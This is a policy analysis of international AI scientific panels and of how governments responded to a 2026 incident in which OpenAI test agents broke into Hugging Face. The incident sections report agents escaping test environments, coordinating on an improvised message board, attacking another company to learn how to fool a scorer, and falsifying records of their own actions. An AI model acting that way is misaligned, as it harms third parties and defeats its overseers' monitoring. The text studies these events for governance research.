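Later wording was less balanced. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the United Nations body that also assesses AI, defined the dilemma as needing evidence to make decisions when "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". This definition mentions the harm of waiting but not the harm of acting unnecessarily. An official who knows only this version may conclude that she should always act early, although waiting can be better when little is lost by a short delay.

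### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the UN panel. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel produces one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with shorter briefs. It may not cover military AI.

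The UN General Assembly adopted these rules without a vote in August 2025, but the United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member.

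| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | A bureau that governments elect | The chair | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Who can change the text | Governments, in the summary | The chair and writers | The members |
| How it reports doubt | Fixed terms for probability and confidence | Descriptions of competing views | "Broad consensus" and a list of evidence gaps |
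| Policy recommendations | No | No | No |
| Frequency | Every six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year, plus briefs |

The panel, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half. According to The National, she said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. In a United Nations transcript of the briefing, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and said that forty scientists who have to agree "don't drift toward the most alarming claim" and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

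Ressa also described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", but according to its disclaimer, no member has to endorse every point. This matters because a rule that lets one member block a finding has very different effects from one that requires most members to support it. In February, Britain had asked the panel to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the former UN negotiator Tony Oweke explains that governments left such procedures out of the founding resolution because they could not agree on them.

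### What a consensus rule does to severe or disputed risks

Suppose a finding is true and the evidence has a 95 per cent chance of persuading each of 40 members independently. All 40 will accept it only about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰), but it would almost always pass if 30 votes were enough. A false finding with an even chance of persuading each member would almost never get 30 votes. Requiring unanimity instead of 30 votes would therefore lose most true findings while excluding hardly any more false ones. Real members discuss the evidence and influence one another, which makes agreement more likely than this, but a lone holdout can still force the others to weaken the text.

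Findings about rare and severe risks are less likely to pass even under the milder rule, because the evidence for them is usually indirect. If that evidence had only a 60 per cent chance of persuading each member, a true finding would get 30 votes about 4 per cent of the time. A consensus rule is therefore a strict standard of evidence. It protects the panel's reputation against false alarms, but it makes the proof required depend on how much the experts disagree, whereas Rudner argued that it should depend on how serious a mistake would be.

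A statement that every member accepts can also leave out the figure an official needs. Suppose that 21 of the 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, 11 put it at 1 per cent and 8 at 20 per cent. All 40 can agree that the chance is at least 0.1 per cent, but their average estimate is about 4.3 per cent. The official whose threshold was 2.5 per cent would reject her rule on the first figure and adopt it on the second. The eight pessimists may be wrong, so the average is not necessarily the better guide. She would learn most from seeing all the estimates and the reasons for them.

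Some of the UN panel's wording gives no indication of probability. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will not violate instructions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes a similar statement by Bengio that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A reader could accept both statements whether they put the chance at one in a million or one in five. The panel was more informative about biological misuse by non-state groups, writing that studies show AI lowering the expertise required but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

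The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works by consensus, but this has not always made its language cautious. In September 2026 it published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It also explains that the brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but does not treat uncertainty about whether one will happen as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

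A panel could keep its consensus findings and add a section on dangers that only some members consider serious, stating how many hold each view and what evidence would change their minds. Politicians might quote the most frightening lines or use the disagreement as an excuse for delay, but they can already do both with existing reports. The IPCC's low-confidence statement about sea level shows that governments will accept this kind of material if it is clearly labelled.

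### A European panel whose warnings have legal effect

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel whose judgement can start a legal procedure. The European Commission selects the panel's members, up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the legal conditions for stricter regulation. An alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.

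After an alert, the Commission may demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict a model or take it off the market. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

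The standard of proof therefore rises with the burden on the company. Reasonable suspicion is enough to start an inquiry, but the Commission needs a substantiated concern before it can order a company to reduce a systemic risk. Casper and colleagues wanted a similar distinction between rules that produce information and rules that limit what developers may do. But an alert does not oblige the Commission to act, so political pressure can still stop the procedure at the next step. The panel also cannot compel a developer to disclose information, though it can ask the Commission to request it.

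### Appointments, speed and scope

Critics of the UN panel worry about who sits on it. Ukraine's delegate alleged that the Russian member had close links with state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Defenders can reply that the Assembly's limits stop any one country or company from filling the panel, and that excluding everyone with industry ties would also exclude people who understand the most advanced systems. A single member with a conflict of interest could block a finding if the panel requires unanimity, but can do little if 30 votes are enough.

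During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in running the panel and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, who represented the developing countries' bloc, argues that too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers.

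Another common complaint is that assessments are too slow. An IPCC-style cycle of six or seven years would be useless for AI, and even a report written in six weeks relied on figures that stopped in May. The panel also depends on research that takes longer. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, by which time the systems have changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that each working group write a semi-annual report and update it six months later. The International AI Safety Report issued two short updates in late 2025, and the UN panel published its brief on Hugging Face about two months after the incident became public. But experts and reviewers have less time to find mistakes in quick reports, and the panel released that brief in an unedited version.

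Critics disagree about whether the assessments focus too much on frontier AI or too little. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose systems, and its 2026 edition narrowed further to emerging risks from the most capable ones. People who share Lofgren's concern about discrimination can object that this neglects harms already happening. The UN report covers seven areas, including agriculture, languages and child safety, so people worried about catastrophe can object that it is too broad. The ban on military subjects also excludes some chemical and biological threats from the UN report.

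Governments and other groups also have different priorities. Organisers of the UN's first conference on AI governance received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and expertise) first. Most other groups put safety first. The choice of subjects can therefore create issue bias towards either capacity-building or safety.

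Two reports with different scopes could correct for this, but they are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report for several of its claims, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

### What governments did with the UN report

At the launch, Secretary-General Guterres told governments, "do not wait". Ressa was unsure whether they would listen. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she asked in an interview published just before the conference in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). An AFP reporter at the launch said that the IPCC had also spent years describing the science without making recommendations, and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that facts and preferences differ and that "when they mix, the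 truth gets distorted", citing the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. Ressa said the recommendations would come in Geneva, where governments were about to meet.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva had no power to prescribe anything. Its founding resolution made it a forum for discussion, with a summary by the two co-chairs as its output. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gave the panel an hour to present its findings. CADE lists the summary's recurring themes as closing gaps between countries, building capacity, protecting human rights and children, and working together. These are closer to the priorities governments had submitted beforehand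 than to the panel's warnings about control, so there is little sign that the panel's report changed the agenda.

Other meetings gave AI companies more direct access to leaders. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that within about six weeks of the Geneva meeting, the G7 group of rich democracies brought executives of frontier AI companies to Évian, France, to meet with its leaders.

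It is too early to conclude that governments have ignored the UN report. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later, although emissions kept rising. The ozone assessments had more effect on policy because the Montreal Protocol required governments to use them when reviewing its limits. No AI treaty gives the UN panel a similar role.

The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will have a somewhat stronger mandate. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The resolution requires them to consider earlier summaries and contributions from other stakeholders, but this instruction does not mention the panel's reports. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (November 2026) suggested that the new co-chairs use the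 panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass" for those consultations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due to publish its next annual report in time for the New York meeting, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*. Researchers could then compare the priorities governments submitted in early 2026 with what they agree in 2027, and see whether any changes follow the panel's findings. The panel has a reason to keep governments interested, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel when it reviews the UN's wider digital agreement in its 2027–28 session.

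## Incident reports and how governments responded to them

On 11 July 2026, ten days after the UN panel published its first report, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The panel had mostly reviewed research on what AI systems might do, whereas the break-in was an actual incident affecting a company that had no part in the test. Governments around the world learned of it at about the same time, and their responses offer a rough way to check whether real incidents influence them more than tests and forecasts do.

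### How an event can lead to a policy

The political scientist John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US government for *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work on proposals that may be years old, and elections and public opinion determine what politicians will support. A policy becomes likely when someone brings the three together during a "policy window", an opportunity that may be brief.

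Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), studied the "focusing event", which can open such a window. He defined it as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests that worse could follow, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. For example, Congress had argued over an oil pollution law for more than a decade, but passed it less than 18 months after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. The spill mattered partly because the proposals already existed. Birkland found that an event has less effect if no organised group is ready to use it.

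### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face also informed law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its staff began investigating an unusual pattern of activity after an internal alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files their agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue,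 as saying he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI could have intervened much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board they had improvised and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to a test but said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time.

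### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI also invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. Their joint report and OpenAI's own came out on the same day, 26 August. In Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the three investigators describe what OpenAI let them see:

| | OpenAI's report | METR and Redwood's report |
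|---|---|---|
| Period | May to July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Evidence | The company's own systems, staff and records | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and interviews with nine researchers |
| Time | About five weeks | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Control of the text | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |
| Main reason for the attack | To find solutions to the test | To learn how the test was scored |

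The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in which some problems were unintentionally impossible. In July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers, and OpenAI's August report largely agrees. But Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answer to any problem. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. The evidence for this motive is the reasoning in the agents' transcripts, which may not fully explain their behaviour.

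The difference affects what a government should do. If the agents were only trying to get answers, better protection for test answers would remove much of the incentive. If they were trying to deceive the scorer, the incident also weakens the case for relying on test scores as evidence of safety. Wijk and colleagues found agents experimenting with ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI also reported such attempts, but said that none of those it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors see.

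METR and Redwood had better evidence on motive than on most other questions. OpenAI excluded its handling of the incident from their remit, along with a later attack in which agents compromised its infrastructure. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argues that this attack probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. This was a form of selective disclosure, although they stated that they had disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions.

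They had also planned to spend only two days on site. For their first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much broader set, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said that their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days. A report sent to officials after the first visit would have been less accurate, despite the investigators' care.

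Even the final version depends on AI analysis, because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often accepted the agents' own view of events, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

### The delay over the Medicare portal

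In August 2026 OpenAI learned of an incident involving its AI and an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI disclosed its role within a day of making the connection, but the victim had already announced the attack.

A developer has some reason to wait before reporting an incident. First accounts are often wrong, as the early reports about motive were, and a company that has to report within hours may report guesses. But a government that finds out weeks later has lost time it could have used to save its own records and check whether anyone was harmed. The European Union's cybersecurity rules for essential services address this by requiring an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.

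A reporting deadline in one country does not necessarily help another. California's law, for instance, requires developers to notify a California office, but not the foreign government whose website was involved in an incident.

### Inquiries in Washington

Two US senators cited the break-in when they wrote to OpenAI in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an investigation. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes him saying that "new, disturbing evidence" prompted it. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley asked 16 questions, set a deadline of 1 October, and said it was reckless of OpenAI to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal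 cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models.

ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) suggests that lawmakers were reacting both to the break-in and to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned that week and accused AI companies of caring more about beating competitors than about safety. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley also used recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. A year earlier he had co-sponsored a bill to make developers submit advanced systems to a federal evaluation programme. He already thought AI was dangerous, but the break-in gave him specific decisions to ask about, such as the one to resume testing on 7 July.

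The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is a clearer example of how the order of events can mislead. It took the first steps in its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers before OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, according to a person with knowledge of the inquiry cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. News of the investigation broke at the end of September, after two months of reports about the break-in. So the incident did not start the investigation, but it probably affected what investigators looked for. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC demanded documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

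The agency's legal powers explain that mixture. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* explains that the investigation appears to rest on a law against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can act under that law without a new AI statute or showing that AI might cause a catastrophe. But it has to connect a containment failure to consumers, for example by showing that a company exaggerated how well its safeguards worked. An agent's attempt to falsify its own records may have little bearing on that legal question, even though it may be the most alarming evidence in the case.

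President Trump drew a different conclusion from the same events. In September he rejected calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. He later promised to "only encourage AI", and said the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to". On 29 September he met AI executives at the White House, where their companies signed a voluntary accord to set up safety systems aimed at major risks such as cyberattacks and the creation of chemical weapons. The meeting produced no move towards new regulation.

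The accord's timing and its reference to cyberattacks are consistent with the incidents having influenced it, but other pressures could have led to the same text. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown that month (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). A voluntary accord may also have appealed to both sides because it made a law seem less necessary.

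The break-in was a problem in Kingdon's sense, and proposals were available. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, said the incident could prompt legislation. He was already co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The two bills would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. But the president preferred to rely on existing law, and Congress had rarely passed even narrow rules for technology companies.

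Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027, according to Daily Sabah's *Remarkable grilling*. Hawley will then probably lose his subcommittee chair, and senators who want binding rules may gain influence. If a bill passes in 2027, the election might be as much a cause as the break-in.

### Responses outside the United States

The European Commission responded with requests for information. A formal request under the AI Act must state its purpose and legal basis. But the Commission had gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, within weeks of the break-in, and would probably have started questioning developers that autumn anyway. The incidents therefore explain what it asked about better than why it asked at all.

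The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It is less clear how far this duty covers models used only internally. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a reporting law that applied only to released products could leave a similar attack unreported.

Britain still had no bill on frontier AI, although its government had promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models. The delay was already two years old when the break-in happened abroad, and the incident did not end it. Lack of information is unlikely to explain the delay, because Britain's AI Security Institute has published its own report on agents misbehaving during cyber tests.

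An Australian parliamentary hearing took up the Medicare case. The link between the incident and the government's response is more direct than in other countries because the incident involved one of the government's own services. In December 2025 the government had set aside plans for mandatory AI guardrails and decided to rely mainly on existing laws. The hearing gave supporters of those plans a chance to revive them, but it did not commit the government to anything.

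The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. The American side announced the agreement after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping. The channel's purpose shows that both governments expect incidents that could affect them, but it does not show that the Hugging Face incident led to the agreement. The two countries had already held official talks on AI risk in May 2024, and a summit also gives officials a reason to find something their leaders can announce.

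These governments mostly used powers and institutions they already had. American senators wrote letters, the FTC issued subpoenas, the Commission used its new regulatory powers, and Australia's parliament held a hearing. The differences partly fit Jasanoff's idea of civic epistemology, since American officials again treated a technical question as a contest with an opponent. But all of the governments could read the same two reports, so the type of evidence does not explain why one investigated and another did nothing new.

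### How often incidents happen

The break-in shows, more convincingly than a test on simulated targets could have, that AI agents can escape a test environment, cooperate and attack another company without anyone telling them to. But one incident is weak evidence of how often such things happen. If a regulator sees one serious incident in a year, and the underlying rate is constant, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that rate runs from about one incident every 40 years to more than five a year. The rate is unlikely to be constant, because developers keep changing the models and the safeguards.

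The rate of participation within the incident also depends on which agents are counted. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board joined the attack (58 per cent). Among the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was under way, Wijk and colleagues put the share at over 90 per cent. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the share of all agents that attacked was at most about 3.5 per cent. None of these figures applies to ordinary users of ChatGPT.

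OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In a later experiment, it found that the settings it uses for ChatGPT could reduce attacks on infrastructure during the same test more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring if it holds elsewhere, but it comes from the company's own test, and a low attack rate can still produce many attacks across enough runs. If one run in 30 led to an attack and the settings cut this to one in 3,000, a million runs would still produce about 330 attacks.

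Evidence also suggests that the behaviour was not unique to OpenAI or to that week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a METR report from May 2026 that documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped from test environments or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all contributed information and access to internal models. Nobody published how many tasks the agents had performed, so the rate of such incidents cannot be calculated.

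METR had described the same kind of behaviour two months before the break-in, but the senators who wrote in September cited the Hugging Face incident, which had a named victim and a date. This supports the idea that a single striking event gets more political attention than a list of smaller ones, even when the list is better evidence of a general problem.

### Who decides what becomes an incident

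Incident counts also depend on what share of its incidents each developer reports. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and reports 8 of them, while another has 40 and reports 4. A regulator who relies on the reports will conclude that the first developer is twice as dangerous, although the second had four times as many incidents. Subramanyam believed the break-in was unprecedented, but said he could not know for sure while reporting remained voluntary.

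Public databases do not solve this, because they cannot record what nobody has disclosed. This break-in would not have been recorded if Hugging Face had not noticed it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, added it to its incident monitor on 20 July, the day before OpenAI admitted its role. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) describes an autonomous agent but does not identify its developer.

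Governments can also discourage the cooperation they depend on. According to reports cited by National Law Review, the FTC planned to seek testimony from METR's researchers. The agency has good reason to question them, but a company may hesitate to invite investigators who could later testify against it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about losing future invitations affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. If companies were legally required to admit investigators after a serious incident, access would depend less on goodwill.

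### Whether the incidents changed policy

Every government in this comparison learned about the Hugging Face incident in the same month, so there is no unaffected group to show what would have happened without it. Australia is the closest to a useful contrast because it had an incident of its own, but its parliament, AI industry and earlier decisions on regulation also differ from those of Britain and the United States.

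Officials' stated reasons help show whether an incident influenced them, but they can be a form of symbolic use. A senator who already wanted an inquiry has good reason to cite the latest incident. An official may also be influenced by a break-in and never mention it. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by checking whether legislators who had taken no position on AI before July 2026 supported the relevant bills more often afterwards. They could also check whether the bills' requirements changed to cover internal models and tests, which earlier debates had often neglected.

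On the evidence up to December 2026, the incidents clearly affected what officials asked about and, at least in the Senate, contributed to new inquiries. Their effect on binding rules is much harder to see. California and New York had passed their frontier AI laws without any comparable event, relying mostly on expert reports, tests and predictions of harm. AI laws can therefore pass without a focusing event, and one serious incident was not enough to produce a federal law within five months.
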